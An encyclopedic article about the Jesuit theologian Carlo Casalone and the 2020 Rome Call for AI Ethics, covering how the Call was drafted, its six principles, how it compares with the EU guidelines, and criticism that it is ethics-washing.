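# Carlo Casalone and the Rome Call for AI Ethics

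## Casalone, the Academy and the drafting of the Call, up to February 2020

The Rome Call for AI Ethics (the Call) is a short statement of principles for the development and use of artificial intelligence. The Pontifical Academy for Life (the Academy), a Vatican body that studies bioethics, signed it in Rome on 28 February 2020 with the other first signatories: Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the Italian government's minister for innovation. Its six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. In spring 2020 Carlo Casalone, an Italian Jesuit who works with the Academy, published a long article in the Jesuit journal La Civiltà Cattolica explaining what kind of document the Call is, how its drafters worked and why companies belonged among the signatories.

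### Casalone's career and post

Casalone was a doctor before he was a theologian. According to his *Curriculum vitae*, he finished his medical degree at the University of Milan in 1981, concentrating on internal medicine and cardiology, and worked as a research physician at the city's Sacco hospital in 1982. The Pontifical Gregorian University's list of his writings, *Principali pubblicazioni*, includes a 1984 study of how cats' nervous systems respond when the heart loses its blood supply. He studied philosophy and theology from 1986 to 1997 and earned his doctorate at the Gregorian, the Jesuit university in Rome. For most of the next decade he helped edit the Milan journal *Aggiornamenti Sociali*, where he wrote about cloning, assisted reproduction, living wills and euthanasia.

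He has also led the Italian Jesuits, who then numbered about five hundred, as he recalled in Otheo's interview *Moraaltheoloog Carlo Casalone*. From 2008 to 2015 he was the Jesuit superior general's delegate for *La Civiltà Cattolica*, where he later published.

Casalone's curriculum vitae lists dates in one column and posts in another. If the two are matched in order, he was a corresponding member of the Academy and a "permanent collaborator" of its scientific section from 2017, and an invited lecturer at the Gregorian from 2018. He therefore held positions at both institutions throughout 2019 and 2020. The author's note to his *‘Humana Communitas’ Human life in the drama of relationships* (2020) fits these dates, describing him as a member of the Academy who teaches moral theology at the Gregorian.

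Under Pope Francis's *Statutes of the Pontifical Academy for Life* (2016), the Pope appoints up to seventy ordinary members, and the Academy's Governing Council chooses corresponding members for their expertise, for five years at a time. The Academy's central office has a scientific section, which handles study and research, and an administrative section. Casalone's post therefore placed him in the section that prepares the Academy's research, but did not give him a seat on the Governing Council.

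### How the Academy came to AI

Pope John Paul II founded the Academy in 1994 for "the defence and promotion of the value of human life". Its traditional subjects are abortion, prenatal diagnosis, euthanasia, palliative care and stem cells. The 2016 statutes kept that purpose, opened membership to experts of any religion and tasked the Academy with convening working groups. In his commentary, Casalone read the new statutes as a push to look beyond particular moral dilemmas and examine the whole approach to life that comes with science and technology.

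The push became more specific on 6 January 2019, when Pope Francis sent the Academy's president a letter, *Humana communitas* ("the human community"), for the Academy's twenty-fifth anniversary. In a commentary first published in *La Civiltà Cattolica* that year, Casalone picked out two fields of work that the Pope was assigning to the Academy. One was global bioethics, where people from different cultures need standards they can all apply. The other was the "emergent and convergent" technologies: nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and the cognitive sciences. They are "convergent" because each contributes to the others. For example, Casalone wrote in his 2020 article that computers make it possible to plan interventions on heredity, while computer scientists borrow the idea of neural networks from the study of the brain.

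In the 2019 commentary, AI came up in connection with robots and had no heading of its own. The Academy devoted its 2019 assembly to "roboethics", the ethics of robotics, and the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro was among the speakers. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, the Academy's president, later told the Italian news site Ofcs.report that Ishiguro had spoken of present-day humans as the last biological generation, a prospect Paglia found chilling. The Academy then chose "The 'good' algorithm? Artificial Intelligence: Ethics, Law, Health" as its theme for 26–28 February 2020 and reserved the last day for the public presentation of the Call.

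Casalone described this history as a single sequence of events, from the Pope's letter to the two assemblies. Paglia's account includes a second starting point outside the Church.

### Brad Smith's visit

In February 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, came to Rome. In the interview with Ofcs.report shortly before the signing, Paglia recalled Smith saying that Microsoft's people were all engineers, condemned to produce something new every week to stay in the market, and that they knew their work could do excellent things in medicine and also terrible ones. Smith wanted the Academy to accompany Microsoft along the way, rather than hold a few joint conferences. Paglia admitted that such a request could be ambiguous, since a company might simply want a seal of approval, but he decided to trust Smith because the Academy would be free of any conditions. It struck him that the process had begun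 at the request of a multinational and not on the Academy's initiative.

Five years later Paglia gave a similar account to Rociola (2024), a journalist at *La Repubblica*. This time he remembered Smith saying that none of the roughly 50,000 engineers at Microsoft's headquarters had a clear idea where the machine's action should stop and the human's begin. Paglia introduced Smith to the Pope. In another interview, with Periódico Avenida, Paglia traced the plan for an ethical, educational and legal charter directly to Microsoft's approach and dated it to 2019.

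These are one man's recollections, but news reports from the time confirm the outline. The Pope received Smith and Paglia privately on 13 February 2019, according to the Associated Press (2019), and they told him about a prize for a doctoral dissertation on AI and ethics. The Jesuit magazine America (2019) reported that the winner would get 6,000 euros, a trip to Microsoft's headquarters and an invitation to present the dissertation at the Academy's assembly in February 2020. Smith said he would attend the assembly too, so his presence in Rome a year later was planned from the start, whatever the two sides had by then agreed about a charter.

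Smith was probably not the first technology executive to contact the Vatican. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar and former engineer who also teaches at the Gregorian, told Tews that large American technology companies and the Vatican began talking in 2016–2017, and that the Pope became personally involved in 2019 (Tews 2025, *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*).

### Algorethics

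Casalone also cited Benanti's 2018 book *Oracoli* for the term "algorethics" (*algoretica* in Italian), which combines "algorithm" and "ethics". He defined it as the ethical development of algorithms and called it an emerging discipline. He compared the term with "bioethics", another invented word that became the name of a field. In both cases, he observed, the people doing the technical work had raised the moral questions: doctors and geneticists in bioethics, and computer and data scientists in algorethics.

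Benanti himself used the idea in a more technical way. On 25 February 2020 he told reporters that machines choose on the basis of numbers, so engineers need a way to express ethical values as numbers and make judgements of good and bad computable (Holy See Press Office, *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly*, 2020). The Call uses the word more loosely, for the ethical use of AI as its six principles define it.

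The difference has practical consequences. One of Benanti's own examples of AI is a program that predicts who will repay a loan. On his account of algorethics, a programmer would have to build some measure of fairness into the calculation. A bank could go a long way towards meeting the Call's version by explaining its decisions and taking responsibility for them, without changing the code. Casalone's definition is closer to the Call's, because he wanted ethical review to follow a technology from research through design and sale to everyday use.

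### Who wrote the Call

Casalone wrote in La Civiltà Cattolica that the text of the Call was the work of a group of experts from different disciplines and different worlds, but he did not name anyone, including himself.

In May 2020 Casalone and seven co-authors, including Paglia, published an article about robotics and AI in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They credited the Call to an interdisciplinary working group that the Academy coordinated, according to the summary in Unisal's *Contributions from the Catholic Church to ethical reflections in the digital era*. Co-writing the article does not mean that they drafted the Call. They were reporting on their own discussions of roboethics, and the Academy had a separate standing group for that subject, which The Southern Cross' *Papal academy fosters moral debate in AI development* describes. There is no evidence that the two groups had the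 same members.

McCormick (2020) reported more simply in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* that the Academy had drafted the charter. He added that Microsoft, which later signed the Call, had hosted representatives of the Academy and given them feedback while they were writing. Drafting was still under way only weeks before the signing, when Paglia told Ofcs.report that "we are drawing up" a Call.

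Cory Labrecque, a theologian and Academy member who attended the signing, described the procedure in more detail in AI and Faith's *The Rome Call for AI Ethics*. He wrote that Church leaders led the project and later submitted the text to the Holy See's Secretary of State for approval. He attributed the text to leading experts on AI, "including some members" of the Academy. Paglia had already told the press that the Call was "not an official text of the Academy" but a set of shared commitments that the Academy was proposing.

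These accounts are reasonably consistent. The Academy started and coordinated the project, a group of members and outsiders wrote the text, Microsoft commented on it, and the Secretary of State had to approve the result. The accounts do not include a list of the people involved.

Benanti is the obvious candidate for such a list. He supplied the vocabulary, and he presented the Call to the press on 25 February with Paglia and Maria Chiara Carrozza, a professor of bioengineering who spoke about AI in medicine. Casalone was not on the panel. But Benanti (2020) described the Call as the Academy's initiative in an article on the signing for the Vatican newspaper, and in his 2025 interview with Tews he spoke of what "we" released and claimed no personal authorship. His standing at the time is also a little unclear. The press office introduced him as an academician, but Francis made him an ordinary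 member only a year later (*Resignations and Appointments, 12.02.2021*, 2021). He may have been a corresponding member before that, like Casalone.

No known source names Casalone as a drafter. Neither his 2023 curriculum vitae nor his list of publications mentions the Call, although the list includes a 2024 glossary on end-of-life care that the Academy issued under its own name. This is weak evidence against his involvement, since an academic might well leave a joint appeal off a list of publications. His post in the scientific section is some evidence for it, as is his account of the drafting, which sounds close to first-hand. He may have helped to write the text or heard about the work from colleagues.

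### Human rights as common ground

Casalone said the drafting required people to listen to one another, look for shared points of reference, and find language that everyone involved could understand and accept. Human rights helped by supplying some of the content and by showing that agreement was possible at what he called an intermediate level.

By this he meant a level between philosophy and detailed law. He conceded that human rights rest on some view of what a human being is, but people from different cultures and religions can agree on these rights without first agreeing on that view. For instance, two drafters can agree that an AI system must not discriminate, even if one grounds human dignity in God and the other in reason. They also don't have to decide which statistical test for bias a regulator should demand.

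Casalone held this view before the Call existed. In his commentary on *Humana communitas*, he described human rights as, in many ways, the terrain on which people of different cultures work out common standards. He connected them with natural law, the Catholic tradition's own answer to the search for a universal ethic. His account of the drafting closely matches these convictions, which is a reason to read it with some caution. The match does not show that he brought human rights into the drafting, since the idea was hardly his alone.

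Benanti remembered a similar aim. He told Tews that the organisers chose "Rome Call" over "Vatican Call" because they wanted something non-denominational that everyone could find at least minimally acceptable. Agreement of this kind has a weakness. On the day of the signing, Stuart Madnick of the MIT Sloan School of Management told McCormick that perhaps nobody would object to transparency, but people might have very different notions of it.

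### The signing

The ceremony took place on 28 February 2020 in an auditorium on the Italian side of the Vatican border, on Via della Conciliazione, the avenue leading to Saint Peter's. Labrecque, who had listened to a dozen academic talks over the previous two days, noticed the change of atmosphere as a giant screen projected the word "renAIssance" over and over. The Pope was ill, so Paglia read out his speech.

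The five signatories were Paglia for the Academy, Smith for Microsoft, executive vice-president John Kelly III for IBM, director-general Qu Dongyu for the FAO, and Paola Pisano, Italy's minister for technological innovation. Casalone's list of names matches the official one in the Rome Call's *The First Signatories*.

Kahn's (2020) *Fortune* article, *In A.I., what would Jesus do?*, lists David Sassoli, then president of the European Parliament, among the signatories and omits Pisano. Kahn was almost certainly wrong. Casalone wrote only that Sassoli was present and expressed the European institutions' interest, and according to the Call's website, Sassoli attended and gave an address. Labrecque's account suggests how the mistake happened. He remembered Paglia, Smith, Kelly, Sassoli and Qu being introduced as speakers that day, and these are the same five people Kahn, publishing within hours,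 listed as having signed.

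## What Casalone said the Call asks for, spring 2020

Casalone's article, *Una ricerca etica condivisa nell'era digitale* ("A shared ethical inquiry in the digital age," 2020), runs to fourteen pages in La Civiltà Cattolica. He began with the speech that Paglia had read on Pope Francis's behalf, then turned to the Call, which he presented as one response to the changes Francis had described.

### Why digital tools are not neutral

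The article opens with Cambridge Analytica, a company that obtained data from millions of Facebook profiles and used them for political advertising. Casalone quoted the Guardian journalist Carole Cadwalladr, who had asked the "gods of Silicon Valley" whether free and fair elections were still possible. He then wrote in La Civiltà Cattolica that the company had influenced the US presidential election in 2017 and the Brexit referendum in 2018.

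Both votes took place in 2016, and he was probably wrong about Brexit altogether. According to Bloomberg's *Cambridge Analytica Wasn't Involved in Brexit Campaign, ICO Says*, Britain's information commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, told a parliamentary committee in October 2020 that Cambridge Analytica had played no part in the referendum beyond some initial inquiries. She was repeating what her letter, reproduced in City A.M.'s *Cambridge Analytica did not misuse data to influence Brexit, watchdog rules*, called an "earlier view". Byline Times (2020) objected that the press was treating a letter of limited scope as a full report, but added that well-informed critics had never tied the company to the Leave campaigns. Brittany Kaiser, a former employee whose book Casalone cited, later published more evidence, and the MP Kevin Brennan suggested to Denham in the House of Commons that it might undermine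 her letter.

Casalone's other example was the phone apps that China and South Korea were using to trace people's movements and meetings during the Covid-19 outbreak. He accepted that there was an emergency, but worried that it would make people comfortable with surveillance more precise than any before.

He used both cases to reject the idea that digital technology is good in itself, or at least neutral. Cambridge Analytica is not very good evidence for this, because someone who thinks tools are neutral can reply that a company misused data. Casalone needed to show that digital tools change people even when nobody misuses them, and his later, more ordinary examples are better evidence. He observed that human memory constantly moves between remembering and forgetting, while a machine keeps whatever people put into it until someone deletes it. A society that stores its past in machines will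 therefore have a different kind of collective memory. He also thought it hardly made sense any more to ask whether someone is online, because devices exchange data all the time, often without their owners noticing.

Francis (2020) had said in *Meeting with the Participants in the Plenary Assembly* that these tools "shape the world and engage consciences on the level of values". He also complained that a few people know everything about the rest of us, while we know nothing about them. Casalone agreed. He preferred to compare data to the air we breathe rather than to oil, the usual comparison. He took the air comparison from a book co-written by Microsoft's Brad Smith.

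### Machines select, people decide

A doctor might choose a treatment after a program has ranked the options. Francis had said that such a personal act now combines a human contribution with an automatic calculation. In the Italian text that Casalone quoted, Francis concluded that the *responsibilities* for such an act are becoming harder to define. The Vatican's English version has only "the contribution of each factor", which leaves out the moral point.

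Casalone argued that responsibility stays with people. Human beings have conscience and free will, and recognise them in one another. They can also question the criteria by which they decide. A machine can interact with other things, but its behaviour comes from someone else's programming. He therefore reserved moral intention, strictly speaking, for human beings. He wrote that machines calculate more than they think, and select more than they decide.

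He treated "autonomy" the same way. A self-driving car is autonomous only by analogy, in that it runs without a driver. It does not know itself or act for reasons it has made its own. Here he followed the *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* (2018) by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, a panel that advises the European Commission. The panel defined autonomy as the capacity to set one's own rules and goals, and called the word "somewhat of a misnomer" for artefacts. It also drew practical conclusions that Casalone did not spell out: nobody can shift moral responsibility onto a machine, and humans must keep meaningful control over systems that affect people.

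Casalone conceded that people can judge a machine's behaviour by the values it respects or violates, so a biased program is still bad even though it has no intentions. He also admitted that programmers cannot fully predict what their machines will do. This creates a difficulty for him, because it isn't obvious who should answer for a harmful result that no single person foresaw. He mentioned terms such as "diffuse responsibility" as approximations, but they describe the problem without solving it.

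The article that Casalone co-signed in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, published on 11 May 2020, covered the related topics of embodiment, agency and intelligence. Unisal's summary mentions a distinction between artificial intelligence, machine intelligence and machine behaviour. The eight authors objected to what they called "a reduction of intelligence to only behaviour". In their view, intelligent behaviour is not enough to show that a robot is intelligent. They added that such machines absorb the culture around them and alter it, and they wanted philosophers and theologians to join the social scientists already studying this with engineers.

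In *Tecnologie digitali ed etica*, Paglia (2021) cited the joint article when he argued that machines only imitate the appearances of intelligence. He wrote that an algorithm, even one with sensors, turns certain aspects of the world into numbers, whereas human intelligence is bound up with desire and with living in a body. This was Paglia's own elaboration, and his co-authors may not all have put it that way.

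The joint article is also more optimistic than Casalone's. In extracts printed in Our Sunday Visitor's *Papal academy fosters ethics, multidisciplinary alliances in AI debate*, the authors described the Christian attitude to technology as "fundamentally confident and welcoming of innovation". Their main reservation was about who benefits, and they wanted new therapies that restore lost abilities, for instance, to reach people fairly.

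### Ethics, education and law

Casalone divided the Call into three strands. The *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (Pontifical Academy for Life, 2020) labels them "Ethics", "Education" and "Rights", but Casalone called the last one *diritto*, Italian for law. Francis's speech also uses "ethics, education and law".

The ethical strand starts from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It requires technical progress to include everyone, serve both humanity and each individual, and care for the planet. Casalone reported these three demands accurately but left out two sentences that are more specific: people must know when they are dealing with a machine, and nobody may ever use AI to exploit people, especially the most vulnerable.

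On education, the signatories wanted new curricula that combine the humanities with science and technology, equal access for the young, and lifelong learning for the old. They also wanted older people to be able to use offline services during the transition, and AI to help people with disabilities study and work. Casalone was most interested in the moral side. The Call says schools should teach pupils to work for the good of the community even when they gain nothing by it. Casalone went further in his summary, writing that pupils should do so even *at the expense* of their own interest.

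Casalone said the legal strand has to turn principles into effective rules. The Rome Call is more cautious, describing legal regulations as indispensable "in some cases". It says new forms of regulation "must be encouraged", above all for technologies such as facial recognition that carry a higher risk to human rights. It also proposes considering "some form of" duty to explain a system's purpose as well as its decision criteria. Casalone mentioned neither facial recognition nor this duty.

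Casalone stressed ethics by design, meaning ethical review at every stage of a technology, which he listed as research, design, production, distribution, and individual and collective use. For a program that diagnoses cancer, an example he didn't use, reviewers would ask which patients' records the researchers collected, what errors the designers tolerated, which hospitals could afford the product and whether a doctor could overrule it. In his speech at the signing, Paglia (2020, *2020 General Assembly of The Pontifical Academy for Life*) wanted the review to begin even earlier, with the choice of which projects to fund. He said appeals to ethical principles are "almost useless" once a product is in its box.

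Casalone supported this with the idea from systems theory that whoever studies a system chooses where it begins and ends. He gave the example of the blood vessels of the lungs, which anatomists can assign to either the circulatory or the respiratory system. Similarly, reviewers of an algorithm can examine only the code, or also the company that sells it and the people it affects.

He called for intermediate bodies to represent users' ethical concerns throughout the process, rather than leaving all this to the conscience of engineers. His example was Engineers Without Borders, which had published a manifesto urging engineers to take responsibility for the social side of their work and universities to teach it. This is an odd choice, because the association's members make technology and don't obviously represent its users.

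### The six principles

Casalone introduced the six principles as a somewhat more precise guide to acting ethically. He listed them in one long sentence without commenting on them individually. Paglia's 2021 article repeats much of this part of Casalone's text almost word for word, so either Paglia borrowed it or both used the same material. Some of the small differences between their versions and the English text are informative.

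**Transparency.** The Call's wording is "in principle, AI systems must be explainable". This could mean that an explanation must at least be possible in theory, or that systems should normally be explainable. Casalone wrote *in linea di massima*, roughly "as a general rule", which suggests the second reading, but he named no exceptions. Kahn pointed out on the day of the signing that some of the most effective machine-learning systems are very hard to interpret, and that the principle does not specify whether makers, users or the people affected must be able to understand them. The section on rights partly answers this, because it would have systems give "individuals" information about the logic behind decisions. The Academy's later brochure, *Rome Call for AI Ethic*, drops the qualification and uses "understandable to all", which is a much harder standard to meet because an explanation that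 satisfies an engineer may be useless to a patient.

**Inclusion.** Under the Call, everyone's needs must be taken into account, so that all can benefit and have the best possible conditions to express and develop themselves. Casalone's version is practically the same. Neither text specifies who has this duty, though it is probably developers, or what they should do when needs conflict. For example, a speech-recognition company might have to choose between spending its budget on a language with few speakers and spending it on people with speech impairments. The brochure reduces the principle to a ban on discrimination, which is easier to apply but overlaps with impartiality.

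**Responsibility** is the only principle that names the people it binds, "those who design and deploy" AI. They must proceed "with responsibility and transparency", and Casalone's Italian has the same requirement, so the definition is partly circular. The European panel had distinguished several meanings of the word, including causing an outcome, having to account for it and having to pay for the damage. The drafters did not choose between these meanings. The brochure is clearer, requiring that someone always take responsibility for what a machine does. This fits Casalone's account of agency well, because in his view a machine cannot take responsibility.

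**Impartiality.** The instruction is "do not create or act according to bias", for the sake of fairness and human dignity. Casalone wrote that one should avoid creating or acting on *pregiudizi*, a word closer to "prejudices". The difference could matter because a hiring program may favour men if its records come from a company that mostly hired men, even though nobody who built it was prejudiced. The principle also includes no measure of fairness. An employer might use the same cut-off score for every applicant or select the same proportion from each group, but it generally cannot do both when the groups' scores differ.

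**Reliability.** AI systems must be able to work reliably. Casalone's sentence gives no more detail than that, and the brochure's is even shorter. As Kahn noted, researchers disagree about how to measure a system's robustness. The principle doesn't set an acceptable error rate or specify who should test a system or under what conditions.

**Security and privacy.** In the Call, systems "must work securely and respect the privacy of users", while in Casalone's version they must work in a way that protects users and respects their confidentiality. He moved the emphasis from securing the system to protecting the person. Paglia put "securely" back a year later. The text does not specify which data a company may collect or how long it may keep them. It also covers only "users", although AI systems often process data about people who have never used them.

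The Call's generality was partly deliberate, since the drafters wanted language that everyone involved could accept. Labrecque wrote for AI and Faith that the task now was to clarify and develop the principles, particularly where they hindered innovation and productivity. Paglia conceded in 2021 that putting them into practice was not automatic.

### The principles applied to Cambridge Analytica

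Casalone never tested the principles on his opening case. The table below does so as an illustration, on the assumption that the company took people's data without their consent and used algorithms to decide which voters saw which political adverts.

| Principle | What it would have forbidden or required |
|---|---|
| Transparency | The company would have had to be able to explain why a voter saw a given advert. It could still have shown the advert. |
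| Inclusion | Very little. The work benefited a client and not everyone, but so does most advertising. |
| Responsibility | Cambridge Analytica would have had to answer for its system. Facebook's share is unclear. |
| Impartiality | Discrimination against a group. Sorting voters by their opinions might count as bias, or as ordinary campaigning. |
| Reliability | Nothing. Accurate targeting would have satisfied it. |
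| Security and privacy | Taking the data without consent, if Facebook's members count as "users". |

The privacy principle is the most relevant here, but it applies only on a generous reading of "users", since the people whose data the company took used Facebook, not Cambridge Analytica's software. The duty to "proceed with responsibility" gives a court no basis for dividing the blame. Casalone recounted that the Guardian and the New York Times accused Facebook of making the harvest possible and then playing it down or hiding it, while Facebook accused Cambridge Analytica of taking the data illicitly.

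If every voter had instead agreed to the use of their data, and the company had published an explanation of its methods and made accurate, unbiased predictions, it could claim to satisfy all six principles while still using what it knew about people's fears to steer their votes. This manipulation of freedom was what had alarmed Casalone in the first place. The Call's best ground for objecting to it is the ban on exploiting people, which appears in the ethical strand but not in Casalone's summary. The Call's introduction also mentions areas of freedom that "algorithmic conditioning" could threaten. A company that read only the numbered list of principles would miss both passages.

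### The comparison with bioethics

Casalone ended by comparing algorethics with early bioethics. He thought that in both fields practitioners had raised the moral questions. He also thought the two fields could work together, because biotechnology and computing were no longer separate. His closing phrase, a new "bridge to the future", alludes to the 1971 book by the biochemist Van Rensselaer Potter that popularised the word "bioethics".

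His claim has good support in the case of AI. The European panel observed in 2018 that some of the most prominent ethical initiatives came from industry, practitioners and professional associations. It cited work by the main societies of electrical engineers and computer scientists, and the 23 Asilomar principles, whose hundreds of signatories were mostly scientists, AI researchers or people from industry. Paglia also recalled that requests from people researching and producing digital systems had prompted the Academy to launch the Call.

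The bioethics half has less support, since Casalone cited only Potter's book for it. His opening example also complicates the story, because in it a journalist confronts Silicon Valley. Outsiders had helped force the question, whatever the engineers were already asking themselves.

The comparison also leaves out who owns the technology. The European panel warned that advanced AI was accumulating largely in private hands and was mostly proprietary. A data scientist with moral doubts about such a system may need an employer's permission to let outsiders examine it.

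## Why Casalone thought the Academy should work with companies

Casalone wanted the companies that make AI systems to help judge those systems. His argument began with the many people who shape a technology before anyone uses it.

### Shared responsibility

Casalone argued in La Civiltà Cattolica that every stage of a technology's development, from research to use, has its own area of responsibility. With a program that ranks job applicants, for instance, researchers pick the records it learns from, designers decide what counts as a good candidate, a sales team promises that it will save time, and a recruiter trusts the ranking. If the program wrongly rejects someone, the recruiter is only the last of several people who contributed. Because companies are involved at these stages, he wrote, they should also help work out the ethics.

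Casalone thought it was not enough to teach end users to handle digital systems properly, or to rely on the moral sense of researchers and programmers. He didn't explain why, but the hiring program suggests an answer. The recruiter cannot see or correct choices that other people made years earlier, and a manager can overrule a programmer who objects to those choices.

Casalone therefore called for intermediate bodies to speak for users. The idea fits the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, which holds that larger institutions should support smaller ones instead of replacing them. Subsidiarity was one of four principles he quoted from Francis's speech, along with human dignity, justice and solidarity. Casalone did not describe how such bodies would work, but a patients' association, for example, might sit on the panel that decides whether a hospital buys a diagnostic program, or comment on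 the program's design before it is finished.

His one example, the Engineers Without Borders manifesto, gives no model for this. Ingénieurs Sans Frontières France's *Manifesto for a Citizenship Training of Engineers* is about how French schools train engineers. The association wants students to study the politics built into technology, to think of their responsibility as collective, and to help citizens take ownership of technical decisions. It complains that the present system sometimes forces engineers to favour private interests, which strongly supports Casalone's doubts about individual conscience. But the association was much warier of business than he was, and wanted companies that fund courses to have no influence over their content.

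Casalone gave the Church a modest role in this work. Citing *Gaudium et spes*, a document of the Second Vatican Council, he wrote that the Academy offers the Church's tradition and experience to a shared search for what is authentically human and can make the world more just. He did not claim that the Academy should direct the others in that search.

The argument has a gap, because being responsible for its waste doesn't mean a factory should help write the rules on dumping. Ethics by design partly fills this gap, since reviewers can't examine a product from the first research onward unless the company lets them in. Renzo Pegoraro, a later president of the Academy, gave a similar reason when the software company Salesforce signed the Call. He told the Rome Call website that such a company can build ethics into AI from the design stage. But this reasoning supports giving outsiders access to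 a company's work, which the Call doesn't do.

### What a "Call" is

Casalone wrote that the partners in a Call each admit to difficulties in their own work and undertake to face them together. In his account, a Call exists only through the dealings between its participants. He distinguished this genre from a joint declaration, an agreement or a treaty, and La Civiltà Cattolica (2023) repeated the distinction three years later.

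The Rome Call belongs to everyone who commits to it. No signatory controls the others or is responsible for enforcing it, and Casalone compared the signatories to the faces of a polyhedron, all on the same level. The Academy started the project and coordinated the drafting, but on this description that gives it no authority over Microsoft's conduct.

Signatories do not have to comply with the recommendations when they sign, and Casalone accepted that some might not yet do so. By signing, they publicly take responsibility for putting the recommendations into effect in their own work, even if it means "paying the costs". This low bar is sensible for a reason Casalone did not give. A document open only to companies that already met every principle would attract few signatures and change nobody's behaviour.

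It is hard to prove that a signatory has broken such a promise, because the Call sets no deadline. If a bank signs and two years later still cannot tell customers why its program refused them a loan, it can reply that it is working on the problem.

Paglia expected companies to face costs, which Casalone treated only as a possibility. In the press release for the signing, reprinted in Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022), Paglia said that joining implies an engagement for industry "in terms of costs" and in how companies develop and distribute products. A second translation, in Rome Call's *Speeches*, has "a relevant engagement in terms of costs", where "relevant" probably renders the Italian *rilevante*, meaning "considerable". Neither man named a product that a company would have to change or a sale it would have to refuse.

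### European principles and American companies

Casalone found it interesting that the six principles were consistent with documents from European Union bodies. He added that nobody could have assumed that large American companies would accept them too.

The first claim is easy to check because one of his footnotes cites the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. The European Commission's expert group on AI published the guidelines in April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. They list seven requirements, which correspond roughly to the Call as follows.

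| The Call | Nearest EU requirement | Some of what the EU group added |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Transparency | Traceable decisions, and explanations suited to the person who receives them |
| Inclusion; impartiality | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Involvement of the people concerned throughout a system's life |
| Responsibility | Accountability | Audits, and a way for people to obtain redress |
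| Reliability | Technical robustness and safety | A fallback plan, accuracy and reproducible results |
| Security and privacy | Privacy and data governance; robustness and safety | Rules on the quality of data and on access to it |
| None of the six | Human agency and oversight | People able to oversee the system and make informed decisions |
| None of the six, though the ethical strand covers the environment | Societal and environmental well-being | Benefits for future generations |

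Casalone was right about the general agreement. The absence of a principle of human oversight is surprising, given how firmly he reserved moral decisions for human beings. The third column matters more because it lists things an outsider could look for, such as an audit or a complaints procedure. The expert group also wrote a list of questions for checking each requirement, which organisations tested between June and December 2019. The final version, published in July 2020, still relied on companies to assess themselves. Even so, the trial version was available when the Call was drafted, and the Call did not refer to it.

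His second claim has much less support. The footnote cites only a chapter in which one executive, Brad Smith, praises a different document, the EU's 2016 law on personal data (the General Data Protection Regulation).

Microsoft had already adopted very similar principles. In *The Future Computed*, Smith and Shum listed fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusivity, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI* dates the list to 2018, two years before the Call. Some of the wording is also close. The Call's principle of responsibility covers "those who design and deploy" AI, and in Microsoft's *AI is built on trust*, the people who "design and deploy AI systems" must be accountable for how those systems operate. Microsoft's version is arguably stricter, because it holds people accountable for results as well as for how they proceed.

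The resemblance is weak evidence that Microsoft supplied the list, even though the company gave the Academy feedback on the draft, because many other organisations were using similar lists. In a report for the Council of Europe (2020), Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena found that voluntary AI guidelines were converging on transparency, justice, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility and privacy. Microsoft was almost certain to agree to the six principles, whoever wrote them.

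### The reasons Smith and Kelly gave

Fabrizio Mastrofini, the Academy's media manager, said that Microsoft and IBM had contacted the Academy because they felt that ethics was becoming more important in technology. America (2020) reported that the Academy invited the two companies to sign. Both accounts can be true if the companies approached the Academy first and were invited to sign later.

Smith's reasons were mostly about bringing different people together. The BBC's *AI ethics backed by Pope and tech giants in new plan* reports that he told the audience some might see the Church and Microsoft as "strange bedfellows", but that a polarised world needed people who could close the gaps. He doubted that anyone would find a single ethics for machines, since humanity had never found one for itself, but he expected to find common ground among the great religions and philosophies. This is close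 to Casalone's view of human rights as a place where different traditions can meet. Smith also told McCormick that signing affirmed Microsoft's commitment to develop AI with a clear focus on ethical issues.

John Kelly of IBM was more open about what a company stood to gain. He said in the press release that society would trust AI more when people saw that it was based on ethics and that companies were dealing directly with questions of trust. He also recalled in RAND's *Catholic Church and Tech Companies Join to Call for Transparency in AI* (2020) that the Pope's main worry was whether AI would be available to everyone or widen the gap between rich and poor. The RAND commentary suggested that the Church could perhaps be most effective on this issue. In *A call for ethical use of artificial intelligence*, Kelly (2020) urged leaders of the other major religions to join, along with more companies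 and governments.

Kelly also told the BBC that the ethical views of IBM and the Academy matched very closely. If so, signing would not have required IBM to change much. Fox Business' *Vatican joins IBM, Microsoft to call for facial recognition regulation* mentions an agreement between IBM and the Vatican-owned Bambino Gesù children's hospital to develop technology for diagnosing and treating brain tumours faster. The company therefore had an interest in good relations with the Vatican, though the agreement doesn't show that IBM signed the Call for commercial reasons.

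### Ethics washing

Karen Hao of *MIT Technology Review* had written in 2019 that organisations' AI guidelines were often vague, and that superficial promises were replacing real action. She called this "ethics-washing", and Axios' *Catholic leaders call for ethical guidelines around AI* (2020) quoted her when it reported the signing. Three days later, The Next Web's *Vatican's AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020) made the same criticism of the Call. It reported that critics of company ethics codes thought firms used them to show they could police themselves and so keep governments from intervening. The Call encouraged new regulation but proposed no mechanism for it, and the article said that trusting companies to follow the principles without legal force would be "blind faith".

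Casalone could have accepted much of this. He never offered the Call as a substitute for law, and he wanted legislators to turn its principles into effective rules. Sassoli also asked for rules at the ceremony. These calls for rules are a fair answer to the suspicion that the Academy was helping companies avoid regulation. They don't show what the companies' motives were, because a firm can welcome regulation in the hope of shaping it. IBM was asking for "targeted regulation" at the time.

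Jay Richards, a Catholic writer at the Discovery Institute, objected from the other side. In Mind Matters' *Why Does the Vatican Need Microsoft?* (2020), he called the Call's content obvious and worried that the Academy was lending itself to "an ecclesiastical version of regulatory capture", in which Microsoft and IBM might help to design rules that hinder smaller competitors. For Richards, Casalone's demand for effective regulation would make things worse. But he did not identify any rule that favoured the two companies, and the Call is too general to contain one. His worry would apply to any later legislation, and Casalone's only safeguard against such capture was his undeveloped idea of intermediate bodies.

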